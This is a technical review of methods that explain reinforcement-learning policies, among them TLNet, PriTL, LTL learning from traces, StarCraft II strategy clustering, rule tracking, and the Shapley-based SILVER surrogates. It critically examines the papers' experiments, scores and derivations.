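The exponential makes low values count more, and the soft maximum reverses the sign in the exponent so that high values count more. Unlike the ordinary minimum, the soft minimum depends on every part with a nonzero weight, so training gets information about all of them. With equal weights, it approaches the ordinary minimum as σ approaches zero. However, Yuasa and colleagues found that a small σ can make training unstable and a very large one can produce nonsensical explanations. They set σ to 0.5.

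At that setting, the soft minimum isn't sound. If one part of an "and" has a value of 0.9 and the other a value of −0.1, the trajectory violates the formula, but with equal weights the soft minimum is 0.019, which counts as satisfied. Raising the 0.9 to 1 even lowers the result, to 0.010. Other learners address this problem directly. *TLINet* (2024), for example, introduces approximations of the maximum that are meant to show correctly whether a trajectory satisfies the formula.

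Over a whole run the error can be much larger. TLNet gives all time steps equal weight, and a capture-the-flag run has 101 of them. If a condition has a value of 0.5 at 100 steps and −0.5 at one step, the ordinary value of "globally" is −0.5, while the soft value is 0.43. With these two values, the soft value becomes negative only when the trajectory violates the condition at 13 or more steps, so "globally" in TLNet is closer to "most of the time". "Eventually" has the opposite problem, because its soft value becomes positive only when the condition is true at 13 or more steps.

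### How the network represents a formula

TLNet's inputs are the robustness values of each predicate and its negation at every time step. Yuasa and colleagues divide each value by the largest possible magnitude in the same direction, so that all values lie between −1 and 1 regardless of the units of measurement. Each node of the network computes the robustness value of one part of the formula, and the network outputs the robustness value of the whole formula.

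The formula again has the form F(task) ∧ G(constraint), and each half has a fixed weight of 0.5. With N predicates, each half consists of N clauses connected by "and". Each clause initially contains all N predicates and their N negations, connected by "or", and every entry has its own weight. Eight predicates give 128 such weights in each half. Training and pruning reduce most of them to zero, and the remaining entries form the explanation.

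A clause could also have its own weight. Yuasa and colleagues avoid these extra parameters by multiplying each clause's weight into the weights of its entries. They prove that this is a valid rewriting of the formula's symbols, but the proof doesn't cover the robustness value. The soft maximum divides by the sum of the weights, so a factor shared by all of a clause's entries cancels out, and the clause's weight is lost unless the network applies it again at the "and".

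For a run with robustness value r, the loss is e^(−r) if the run comes from the target policy and e^r if it comes from the random walk. When r is 0.5, the loss is 0.61 for a target run and 1.65 for a random one. Training therefore pushes r up on the target's runs and down on the random ones.

### Making the formula shorter

Before training, a filter removes predicates that behave similarly in both sets of runs. For each set, it computes the shares of runs in which the predicate is always true, sometimes true and never true. It removes the predicate if the cosine similarity between the two vectors of shares is at least 0.99. This can remove safety conditions. If the target policy never touches an obstacle and the random walk touches it in 12% of its runs, the similarity is 0.991, so the formula cannot include the obstacle predicate.

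The training loss includes two penalties. One multiplies a predicate's total weight in the task by its total weight in the constraint, which discourages TLNet from using the same predicate in both halves. The other multiplies an entry's weights in different clauses of the same half, which discourages repetition among clauses.

After training, the pruning step removes all zero weights and the smallest remaining one, rescales the rest and trains again. It repeats this up to 34 times in capture-the-flag, and stops early if the task or the constraint has only one weight left. This guarantees that neither is emptied, but if one reaches a single weight first, the other can be left with unnecessary predicates.

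### The experiments

Yuasa and colleagues explain seven target policies. Five play capture-the-flag as the blue agent, each against a red agent that follows fixed rules but moves randomly a quarter of the time:

- Capture: red heads for the blue flag.
- Capture 0: red does the same, but blue's training included no reward for killing red.
- Fight: red pursues blue.
- Patrol: red guards a border region.
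- Mix: red pursues blue when blue is in red territory and otherwise heads for the blue flag.

In the sixth task, Fetch Push, a robot arm must push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In the seventh, a robot must reach a goal while a chaser follows it. The first six tasks have eight predicates and the last has ten, including some unrelated to success. All seven policies learned from ordinary rewards, such as +1 for capturing the flag and −0.01 per time step, so no formula is correct by construction.

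For each policy, the researchers recorded 500 runs and compared them with 500 runs of a random walk. They used 80% of the runs for training and the rest for testing, and trained TLNet ten times from different random starting weights.

The paper compares TLNet with three other methods. Two of them, NN-TLI and STONE, ran on TLNet's architecture. NN-TLI removes every weight whose removal on its own doesn't change accuracy, and STONE keeps only the three or five largest weights. The third builds a decision tree and produces STL formulas without weights.

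The table shows TLNet's most frequent explanation for each policy.

| Policy | Eventually | Globally | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | blue is at the red flag | blue is at the red flag (0.30) or red is not at the blue flag (0.70) | 6 of 10 |
| Capture 0 | blue is at the red flag | blue is at the red flag (0.31) or red is not at the blue flag (0.69) | 8 of 10 |
| Mix | blue is at the red flag | blue is at the red flag (0.44) or red is not at the blue flag (0.56) | 6 of 10 |
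| Fight | blue is at the red flag | blue is at the red flag (0.33) or blue is not next to red (0.67) | 7 of 10 |
| Patrol | blue is at the red flag | blue is at the red flag (0.52) or red is not in blue territory (0.48) | 7 of 10 |
| Fetch Push | the block is at the target | the gripper touches the block (0.41) or the block is at the target (0.59) | 10 of 10 |
| Navigation | the robot is at the goal | the robot does not touch the chaser (1.0) | 7 of 10 |

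These formulas are much easier to read than NN-TLI's, one of which contains 14 predicates. They are also more complete than STONE's, which never include both a task and a constraint.

### Reading the weights

The first explanation means that blue eventually reaches the red flag and, at every step until then, red is not at the blue flag. Capture and Mix would have the same explanation without weights, but "red is not at the blue flag" has a weight of 0.70 in Capture and 0.56 in Mix. Yuasa and colleagues attribute the difference to the opponents. The Capture opponent goes after the blue flag more aggressively, so blue learns to defend more, while blue concentrates more on attacking against the Mix opponent.

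This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers don't report how often each blue policy stays back to defend, or how much the weights vary among the runs that produced the same formula. The first version of the paper, from 2025, has a scenario called Roomba in place of Mix. It seems to be the same experiment, since the accuracy scores, conciseness scores and baseline formulas are all identical. In Roomba, the weight of "red is not at the blue flag" was 0.65, which is much closer to 0.70. If the Roomba and Mix weights come from training runs on the same policy, chance could explain much of the difference between Capture and Mix.

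The soft maximum also isn't very sensitive to these weights. In a state where "blue is at the red flag" has a value of −0.5 and "red is not at the blue flag" has a value of 0.5, the Capture weights give 0.445 and the Mix weights give 0.404. Both are clearly positive, so the choice between the two pairs of weights matters little for telling the two sets of runs apart.

Capture and Capture 0 provide better support, because their weights differ by only 0.01. Yuasa and colleagues argue that the reward for killing red should make no difference, since blue has to stop red anyway to win. We would expect similar weights if blue learned the same behaviour in both cases.

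The red flag appears in both the task and the constraint of every capture-the-flag explanation, despite the penalty against this. Yuasa and colleagues attribute this to the fixed weights of 0.5, which leave the constraint as the only place to express a priority between attack and defence. The stopping rule may also contribute. The task in each of these explanations has only one weight left, so pruning would have stopped there even if the constraint still contained an unnecessary predicate.

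### Conciseness, consistency and strictness

Yuasa and colleagues propose three scores for the quality of an explanation. Each score is an average over the two halves of the formula, and a missing half counts as zero.

- Conciseness is 1/m for a half with m predicates.
- Consistency compares the formulas from the ten training runs, ignoring weights. It is the share of runs that produced the most common version of a half, divided by the number of different versions. If six runs agree and the other four produce two more versions, the score is 0.6/3 = 0.2.
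- Strictness is 1/(P − C + D), where P is the number of predicates that could appear, C is the number of "ands" and D is the number of "ors". It is meant to penalise catch-all formulas.

| Policy | Accuracy | Conciseness | Consistency | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Capture 0 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Mix | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Fight | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
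| Patrol | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Fetch Push | 0.99 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Navigation | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

The reported conciseness and strictness scores don't quite match their definitions. The Fetch Push explanation has one predicate in the task and two in the constraint, so its conciseness should be 0.75, but the reported value is 0.42, which fits 1/(m + 1) instead of 1/m. The strictness scores are about twice what the definition gives. Both discrepancies also affect the baselines, so TLNet still scores better than NN-TLI and STONE on conciseness and consistency, and at least as well on strictness.

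Part of this advantage comes from how the scores are defined. In Fight, STONE returned "eventually, blue is at the red flag" in all ten runs. No formula could be shorter or more stable, yet it scored only 0.25 for conciseness and 0.50 for consistency because it has no constraint. TLNet's stopping rule guarantees a constraint, whether or not the data support one. The decision trees returned the same formula every time and scored higher than TLNet for consistency in Capture, Capture 0, Fight and Mix. They also scored higher for conciseness in Patrol, 0.50 to 0.38, although the trees' conciseness scores seem to be in the wrong rows, because 0.50 fits their formula for Fight.

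Strictness depends only on the number of "ands" and "ors", so it can't detect a formula that is trivial for another reason. For example, the trivial formula "eventually not at the goal" has the same strictness as "eventually at the goal".

The low consistency scores matter more to someone who wants to use TLNet. If all ten runs had produced the same task, consistency would be above 0.5 even if their constraints differed. It is below 0.5 in Capture, Capture 0 and Mix, so in each of them some runs produced a different task and some a different constraint. Someone who trains TLNet only once on one of these policies could easily get a different explanation from the one in the table. Training it ten times and counting how often each explanation appears would take less than half an hour.

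### What the accuracy measures

The accuracies in the table, from 0.87 to 0.99, are the shares of test runs that the formula classifies correctly. They don't measure how well the formula predicts the policy's actions. A different policy that also captures the flag would probably be classified as the target nearly every time.

Most of the accuracy comes from the task half of the formula. In Fight, STONE's formula has no constraint and reaches 0.93 to 0.94, compared with 0.94 for TLNet. In navigation, "eventually, the robot is at the goal" reaches 0.96 by itself, and TLNet reaches 0.97 with the constraint about the chaser. That difference is two of the 200 test runs per policy, and it is no larger than the standard deviation across training runs. High accuracy is therefore very little evidence for the constraint, which is the half that matters most for safety.

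The lowest accuracy fits the same pattern. According to the first version of the paper, the target policy in Roomba succeeded in 77.5% of its games, while the other capture-the-flag policies succeeded in over 97%. If a random walk almost never captures the flag, checking whether blue captured it would be right about 89% of the time. All the methods scored between 0.87 and 0.89 in Mix.

A formula can have high accuracy without being true. STONE's explanation for Fetch Push is that the block is at the target at every step. Yuasa and colleagues call this incorrect, since the block can't be there from the start, but the explanation's accuracy is 0.97. In Patrol, the most common NN-TLI formula requires red to be both at the blue flag and not at the blue flag at every step. No run can satisfy that, yet NN-TLI's average accuracy was 0.93. If the researchers had evaluated such formulas with ordinary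 minimums and maximums, every run would have counted as random and accuracy would have been about 50%. The accuracies therefore measure how well the smoothed robustness values classify runs, and the formula a person reads may be false of those same runs.

TLNet's explanation for Fetch Push has this defect. When a run starts, the gripper has not reached the block and the block is not at the target, so the constraint is false. The first version of the paper attributes the error to the smoothing, which gives too little weight to a short, early violation. An engineer who took "globally" literally and used the formula to monitor the robot would get an alarm at the start of every run. Evaluating the finished formula with the ordinary robustness rules would reveal such errors with almost no computation.

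### The choice of negative trajectories

TLNet also missed a constraint that the researchers expected in Fetch Push, that the gripper doesn't touch the obstacle. They suspect that the gripper touched it too rarely in the recorded runs. A robot arm that moves at random may seldom reach the obstacle. If so, avoiding it doesn't distinguish the target policy, and the filter may remove the predicate before training starts. The decision tree's formula complicates this explanation, because it appears to be exactly the missing constraint and has an accuracy of 0.99. That accuracy would be possible only if the random arm touched the obstacle in nearly every run, unless the tree used a different distance threshold or the table contains a misprint.

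In either case, if a random robot also happens to avoid some danger, TLNet's training does not push the formula to include that danger, however carefully the target policy avoids it.

Yuasa and colleagues tested how much the negative runs matter by replacing the random walk with a policy that always takes the target policy's least likely action. They did this only for Capture, where they also tested TLNet without each of its simplification steps.

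| Version of TLNet | Accuracy | Conciseness | Consistency | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| No filter | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| No penalties | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| No pruning | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Least likely actions as negatives | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Pruning makes the largest difference. It improves accuracy even though it removes parameters, because an unpruned clause can contain both a predicate and its negation. Such a clause is true in every state, so it doesn't help to separate the runs.

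Using the least likely actions for the negative runs barely changed the scores in Capture, so they don't depend on how the negative runs are bad. This answers only a small part of the worry, because the researchers report the scores but not the formulas, and different formulas can have the same scores. More importantly, both kinds of negative run come from an agent that isn't trying to win, so almost anything a competent player does would separate the target from either one.

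A harder test would use a policy that captures the flag just as often but leaves its own flag undefended. The task would then not distinguish the two policies, so TLNet would have to find the difference in the constraint. Methods that contrast two trained policies start from such comparisons. Yuasa and colleagues plan to improve the negative data in future work.

They also list user studies, which they haven't done. Conciseness, consistency and strictness are properties of formulas, and nobody has tested whether people with a higher-scoring explanation understand the policy better. The weights in particular need testing, since a reader could mistake 0.70 for a probability or for the share of time blue spends defending. A study could show people the Capture explanation, ask them what blue will do when red approaches its flag, and compare their answers with what the policy does.

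## Telling policies apart by temporal logic formulas

TLNet contrasts the target policy with a random walk. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) contrasts trained policies with each other, using a tool called PriTL. A user gives PriTL a set of positive policies and a set of negative ones, and it looks for a short formula that is true of every positive policy and of no negative one.

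A policy and its environment together form a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for every move between them. PriTL uses this chain, rather than recorded runs, to compute how likely the agent is to satisfy a formula, so the result doesn't vary with the choice of runs. But the method needs the environment's exact transition probabilities, and the chain must be small enough to compute with.

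### The probability operator

When chance plays a part, even a good policy sometimes fails, so few interesting LTL formulas are true of all its runs. Probabilistic LTL (PriTL) adds an operator for the probability that a run satisfies a formula. For example, P>0.9[F goal] is true of a policy if the agent eventually reaches the goal with a probability above 0.9, whereas F goal is true or false of a single run. PriTL can also join such statements with "and" or "or".

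Suppose a delivery robot works on a slippery floor. One policy passes a charger on the way to the goal, and another heads straight for the goal but sometimes slides past the charger by accident. The size of a formula is the number of its operators and predicates, and a negated predicate counts as one.

| Formula | Size | Charging policy | Direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
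| F charger | 2 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| F(charger ∧ F goal) | 5 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

"Eventually at the goal" is probably the most important fact about either policy, but it is true of both in nearly every run, so it doesn't distinguish them. "Eventually at the charger" does, and with a threshold halfway between the two probabilities, the explanation is P>0.55[F charger]. The last formula also separates the policies and describes the charging policy better, because it includes the goal and the order of the visits, but a method that looks for the shortest formula won't return it.

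If the other policy instead went to the goal, then to the charger and then back to the goal, "eventually at the charger" would be true of both. The shortest separating formula would then be ¬goal U charger, meaning that the robot doesn't reach the goal until it has been at the charger. The charging policy's explanation would change even though the policy stays the same. Neither explanation shows why the robot visits the charger, which could be because of a low battery or a less slippery route.

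### Learning a short formula from labelled traces

PriTL extends an older problem, in which the examples are traces. A trace lists the predicates true at each step of a run. Given positive and negative traces, the task is to find the shortest LTL formula that is true of all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that empties wastebins. In a positive trace it visits an office and then the rubbish container, and in a negative trace it visits them in the opposite order. One separating formula is true if the robot eventually visits the office and later the container. If there are also negative traces in which the robot crosses a wet area, the formula needs a second part, G(not wet).

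If no trace is in both sets, a separating formula always exists, because a formula can spell out every step of every positive trace. Such a formula only repeats the data, so a useful explanation needs a short formula, which is hard to find. The number of possible formulas grows about sevenfold with each unit of size. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) proves that the problem of finding a short separating formula is NP-complete for three restricted versions of LTL, and *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves hardness for the full logic. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

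Exact search guarantees the smallest formula that fits all the traces. Approximate search gives up either the perfect fit or the minimal size. Some methods, such as TLNet, accept a few misclassified traces. This is sensible when labels may be wrong, because an exact method must fit the wrong labels too. Other methods accept a longer formula. Scarlet, a tool by Raha and colleagues, usually finds a separating formula early and then replaces it with shorter ones for as long as it runs.

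*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking all formulas becomes impractical not far beyond size 8, and that Scarlet is unreliable above size 15. The paper's tool, Bolt, checks all formulas up to a fixed size, then builds larger ones only by combining these with "and" and "or". With a limit of one minute per task, Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 tasks, while Scarlet solved 11,468.

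A short formula that fits every trace may still be the wrong one, because many others may fit too. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) keep all the formulas that fit and ask for labels on new traces that two of these formulas classify differently. Starting from ten labelled traces, their method needed an average of 6.2 more labels to identify the right formula when any sequence of events was possible.

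Some formulas can't be distinguished in a real environment. In Taxi, a standard test environment, "eventually delivers the passenger" and "eventually picks up the passenger and then delivers" are true of the same runs, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger without picking them up. Other formulas differ only in rare runs. A less thorough version of the search gave a wrong formula 135 times in such environments, and testing each one on up to 300 random runs detected the error in only 21 cases.

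### How PriTL searches

Roy and colleagues combine four procedures:

1. **Enumeration.** PriTL builds formulas in order of size, starting from the predicates and their negations. It allows at most two levels of nested temporal operators, because people find deeper nesting hard to read, and it skips formulas that are equivalent to shorter ones, such as F F goal.
2. **Threshold search.** For each formula, a program called PRISM computes the probability of satisfying it under every policy. It turns the formula into an automaton, tracks the automaton's state alongside the Markov chain, and solves for the probability numerically. PriTL takes the lowest probability among the positive policies and the highest among the negative ones. If the first exceeds the second by more than 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between them.
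3. **Pruning.** If a formula has probability 0 in every state of every positive chain, or 1 in every state of every negative chain, PriTL doesn't use it to build larger formulas. No shortest solution can contain it.
4. **Combination.** PriTL gives each remaining formula the threshold that classifies the most policies correctly. It ranks the formulas by this number and their size, and joins the best ten with all the others using "and" and "or".

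PriTL is guaranteed to find a solution if a single formula within the limits on size, nesting and probability gap separates the two sets, so a search that finds nothing rules out any such formula. When Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a secret-sharing protocol, PriTL found a difference for small numbers of secrets but none for larger ones. So for the larger numbers, no single formula up to size 6 separates the versions by more than 0.05. A combination of formulas might still separate them, because the last procedure doesn't try every combination.

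### Policies trained on Frozen Lake

The main case study uses Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with two campsites (a and b) and several holes (h). The agent moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Roy and colleagues wrote tasks in LTL and trained policies on them with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values. They trained ten positive policies on one task and ten negative policies on a weaker or different task.

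| Positive task | Negative task | Formula found | Total states | Formulas checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a | P>0.76[G ¬h] | 2,500 | 24 of 24 | 1.8 s |
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a, or G ¬h | P>0.76[¬h U a] | 1,900 | 110 of 186 | 3.4 s |
| F G a ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h | P>0.49[F G a] or P>0.49[G F a] | 2,700 | 112 of 186 | 4.9 s |
| G F a ∧ G F ¬a ∧ G ¬h | F G a ∧ G ¬h | P>0.5[G F ¬a] | 900 | 50 of 186 | 3.9 s |
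| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h, or F b ∧ G ¬h | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 3,200 | 476 of 7,314 | 24.1 s |

The formulas are short and identify real differences. In the fourth row, for example, the positive agents keep leaving the campsite, while the negative agents settle there. Computing probabilities takes up nearly all of the runtime.

The formulas also omit much of what the positive policies do. In the last three rows, every positive policy learned to avoid the holes, but the explanation omits this because the negative policies avoid them too. In the first row, the explanation contains only the holes, although every positive policy also reaches the campsite. Someone who saw only P>0.76[G ¬h] might think the agent never moves.

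The thresholds are also easy to misread. All the positive policies in the first row complete their task with a probability above 0.99, so they fall into a hole less than 1% of the time, not 24% as the threshold of 0.76 might suggest. That threshold is the midpoint between this probability and that of the most careful negative policy, which must be about 0.53. Reporting both probabilities would be clearer.

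It is also unclear how far the formulas apply beyond these policies. Roy and colleagues checked each policy every ten training episodes and saved the first ten versions that passed 0.99. These versions were saved so close together that they may be nearly identical, so a formula that is true of all ten might not be true of a policy retrained from scratch.

### Good and poor policies for the same task

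In another experiment, Roy and colleagues compared policies trained on the same task. The positive policies completed it with a probability of at least 0.95, and the negative ones with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. One task, F(a ∧ F b), was to visit campsite a and then campsite b. With ten policies, PriTL returned P>0.97[F b]. With larger samples, it returned P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b], which covers visits to both campsites but doesn't specify their order.

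The missing order is surprising, because Roy and colleagues had sorted the policies by their probability of satisfying F(a ∧ F b), so that formula separates them by design. It also has size 5, the same as the conjunction that PriTL returned. The likely reason is the order of the search. PriTL can build the conjunction as soon as it has checked "eventually a" and "eventually b", which have size 2, and from then on it considers only formulas smaller than 5. The absence of the order is therefore no evidence that the order doesn't matter to the agent. (The same shortcut accounts for part of the saving in the last row of the table, since most of those 7,314 formulas have size 5.)

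Sampling more policies can make an explanation more complete. For the task of visiting a repeatedly and b at least once, PriTL returned only "eventually b" from samples of up to 40 policies, but it returned both requirements from samples of 50 and 60. Each additional negative policy may fail in a new way, which the formula then has to exclude.

Adding policies doesn't help explain behaviour that both sets share, such as avoiding holes. One remedy would be to report formulas that are highly probable in both sets alongside the separating formula. PriTL already computes these probabilities but doesn't report them. In the delivery example, the list would include F goal, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99. The list would need filtering to remove catch-all formulas.

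### Strategies in StarCraft II

A single policy can also behave very differently across situations, so one formula for all its runs is either long or vague. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, therefore cluster an agent's runs and look for formulas that describe each cluster. Their agents play combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II, where they must destroy an enemy command centre. They can capture other buildings on the way, including the Starport, which provides aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down.

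The researchers recorded 1,000 runs each of a hand-written expert, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and an agent that acts at random. They described every step with 51 features and grouped runs with similar conditions and action sequences. This gave four clusters each for the expert and the trained agent.

They fill in two templates: "in condition C, the agent then does A for d steps" and "the agent does A until it achieves G". They report that searching for the shortest formula that fits the runs always gives trivial formulas in StarCraft II, because so many conditions never change. The action needs to occur in only a certain share of the steps, between 70% and 100%, since a trained agent rarely does anything without exception. A formula's score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the share of the cluster's runs that satisfy it and the share of the random agent's runs that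 do.

The expert follows known rules, so its formulas can be checked against them, and they match well. For example, in every run of one cluster, the expert's aircraft attack the command centre for 60 steps once it has them, which the random agent almost never does. The trained agent destroys the command centre in only 13% of its runs, compared with 52% for the expert. But in one cluster of 158 runs, it follows the same plan of capturing the Starport and attacking from the air. It destroys the command centre in 70% of these runs, and these roughly 110 successes are nearly all it has. A single formula for all its runs would probably not have shown this plan.

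Sequeira and colleagues compare each cluster only with the random agent, not with the other clusters. Two of the expert's clusters have the same top goal, which is for ground units to attack the command centre until it is gone. These formulas show that the expert isn't playing at random, but they don't explain why the two clusters count as different strategies. Using the other clusters as negative examples would address this.

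The results for another cluster are doubtful. The trained agent's two remaining small clusters contain 205 runs and two runs. The researchers draw no conclusions from the two-run cluster, but they conclude from the larger one that the agent learned to capture a building before approaching the command centre. Yet every share reported for the 205-run cluster is exactly 0.5 or 1, as it would be for two runs, while the shares reported for the two-run cluster include 0.96 and 0.85, which two runs can't produce. The labels are probably swapped, so the conclusion seems to rest on two runs.

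The score does not reflect this. A formula that is true of one of those two runs scores 10.82, higher than any formula for the cluster of 158. If the random agent never satisfies a formula, the calculation replaces the agent's zero share with a tiny constant, which makes the divergence very large no matter how few runs the cluster contains.

### Tracking rules that a person has written

In *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024) start from rules that a person writes about what the agent should do, instead of searching for rules. Their method gives each rule a status at every step of a run. A rule is active while the agent still has to do something to fulfil it, satisfied at the step where that requirement ends, inactive when it currently requires nothing, and violated if the run breaks it.

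In one experiment, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. The rule G(key → F door) requires the agent to open the door at some point after reaching the key. After 20 rounds of training, the agent reached the key and then opened the door in only one of 25 runs. In 20 runs it reached the key but never opened the door, and in the other four it never reached the key. Under ordinary LTL, those four runs satisfy the rule, because it requires nothing until the agent reaches the key. The status "inactive" distinguishes them from the run that succeeded. After 40 rounds, 11 of 25 runs succeeded. The reward curve shows that the agent is improving, but not which steps it has learned.

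*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes the same problem on Frozen Lake. Two paths reach the goal and satisfy the rule that the agent must visit a "reset" cell after visiting an "act" cell. One path visits both cells, and the other never visits the "act" cell. A stronger rule, that the agent never visits the "act" cell, distinguishes the paths because only the second satisfies it.

Brindise and colleagues also used five rules to follow an agent through 3,400 steps of Minecraft. At step 600, their method reported that the agent had a wooden pickaxe but couldn't yet make a stone one because it had no cobblestone. A query took 2.45 seconds on average. Four of the five rules describe game mechanics, such as which materials a tool requires, so every policy has to obey them. The status of these four rules shows how far the agent has got, but not what it prefers to do.

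Rules about choices would be more informative. Brindise and colleagues give the example of a drone that must visit its charging station before any other location if its battery is low. For the delivery robot, such a rule would test whether the robot charges because it needs to, which P>0.55[F charger] does not show. However, rule tracking covers only the rules that somebody wrote, while PriTL can find a difference that nobody had thought of, as long as the predicates can express it.

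The method also needs the complete run. Whether the door rule is active or violated at step 10 depends on whether the agent opens the door later, so an operator watching a live agent can't yet know the status. Brindise and colleagues suggest extending the method to unfinished runs, and they have not yet studied whether the method helps its users.

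## Linear decision boundaries for CartPole and MountainCar

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) explains policies with linear surrogates instead of temporal formulas. Its method, which later papers call SILVER, reduces a policy with two actions to the sign of a weighted sum of the state's features. SILVER uses Shapley values to look for states in which the policy is about to switch actions, and fits a linear boundary through those states alone. Plain imitation would instead fit the sum to the policy's choices in all the states it visits.

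Li and colleagues tested SILVER on two small control tasks, CartPole and MountainCar, with three target policies for each. In five of the six cases, the surrogate earned at least as high a return as its target. However, the derivation contains mistakes, and two of the six printed rules would never get the car to the goal in standard MountainCar.

### Shapley values of a policy

Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its players. A player's share is how much the earnings rise when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats and a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass a vote but none can alone,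 so each party has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with two seats.

For a policy, the players are the features of a state and the earnings are the policy's output. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all sets C of the other features, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the policy's output when only the features in C are known.

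A neural network needs all its inputs, so v(C) needs a definition when some features are unknown. Li and colleagues define it as the policy's mean output over all the states that the policy visits and that share the known values. If no features are known, v(C) is the mean action over all visited states, ā.

Suppose a car in a valley always accelerates in the direction it is already moving, and the actions are −1 for left and 1 for right. This policy depends on the car's velocity but not its position.

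| Side of the valley | Moving | Share of visited states | Action | Shapley value of position | Shapley value of velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | 40% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| left | left | 10% | −1 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| right | right | 10% | 1 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| right | left | 40% | −1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

In the first row, the velocity alone determines the action, so v is 1 when only the velocity is known. On the left side of the valley, the car accelerates right in 80% of the visited states and left in 20%, so v is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when only the position is known. The mean action is 0, so v is 0 when neither is known. If the velocity is added first, it contributes 1 and the position contributes 0. If the position is added first, it contributes 0.6 and the velocity contributes the remaining 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.7 for the velocity and 0.3 for the position.

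The two values add up to 1, which is the action minus the mean action. This is the efficiency property, and it is true of every state:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = π(s) − ā

### From Shapley values to a linear rule

SILVER has five steps:

1. It runs the target policy, samples states from the runs (100 runs per policy in CartPole) and computes the Shapley values of all the features in each state. The list of these values is the state's Shapley vector.
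2. It divides the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. The clustering algorithm, k-means, tries to place every vector close to the centroid of its cluster, which is the mean of the cluster's vectors.
3. It looks for boundary points, which are about equally far from the centroids of two clusters. Li and colleagues treat these as states in which the policy is equally likely to choose either action.
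4. It looks up the original state of each boundary point. Recovering a state from its Shapley vector would be difficult in general, but SILVER stores every sampled state together with its vector.
5. It fits a linear regression through the boundary states. The result is a function f₀₁ of the state, and the agent takes action 0 if f₀₁ is positive and action 1 otherwise.

The clustering step assumes that states with similar Shapley vectors lead to similar actions. Li and colleagues base this on the symmetry property, which gives equal values to features that contribute equally. But that property compares two features within one state, so it does not imply that two states with similar vectors lead to similar actions. K-means also does not use the actions, so a cluster can contain states in which the policy acts differently. Grouping the states by the policy's action would be simpler and would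 avoid this problem.

### Mistakes in the derivation

Li and colleagues define a boundary point between clusters i and j as the vector X that minimises

‖X − μᵢ‖² − ‖X − μⱼ‖²

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the centroids. This expression has no minimum. With a single feature and centroids at −0.5 and 0.5, it simplifies to 2X. It is 0 halfway between the centroids, −1 at the left centroid and −4 at X = −2, and it keeps falling further to the left. A search that covers only the stored vectors does have a minimum, but it returns a vector on the far side of one cluster, which is the opposite of a boundary point.

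The formula makes sense if it refers to the absolute value of the difference, which is smallest where the two distances are equal. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) extends the method to Atari games. Its algorithm includes the absolute value and searches only the stored vectors, although the formula in its main text also omits the absolute value.

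The proof that a separating plane exists contains another mistake. By the efficiency property, the Shapley values of any state with action a add up to a − ā. If the two actions are a₀ and a₁, the sums are a₀ − ā and a₁ − ā, so the plane halfway between the two groups consists of the vectors whose values add up to

(a₀ + a₁)/2 − ā

Li and colleagues instead print ā + Δa/2, where Δa is the difference between the two actions. Suppose a CartPole policy pushes left (action 0) and right (action 1) equally often, so that ā is 0.5. The Shapley values then add up to −0.5 in states where it pushes left and 0.5 in states where it pushes right, and the midpoint is 0. The printed formula gives 1, which puts both groups on the same side of the plane. The mistake doesn't affect the rules, because the algorithm uses the centroids, not this plane.

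Correcting the plane reveals a bigger problem. Li and colleagues prove that all Shapley vectors of a deterministic policy are equally far from the separating plane, and they describe this as the foundation of the surrogate. But this means that no vector is on the plane or closer to it than the others. A car that is barely moving is close to the point where the policy in the table switches its action, yet its Shapley values add up to 1 or −1, just like those of a car at full speed.

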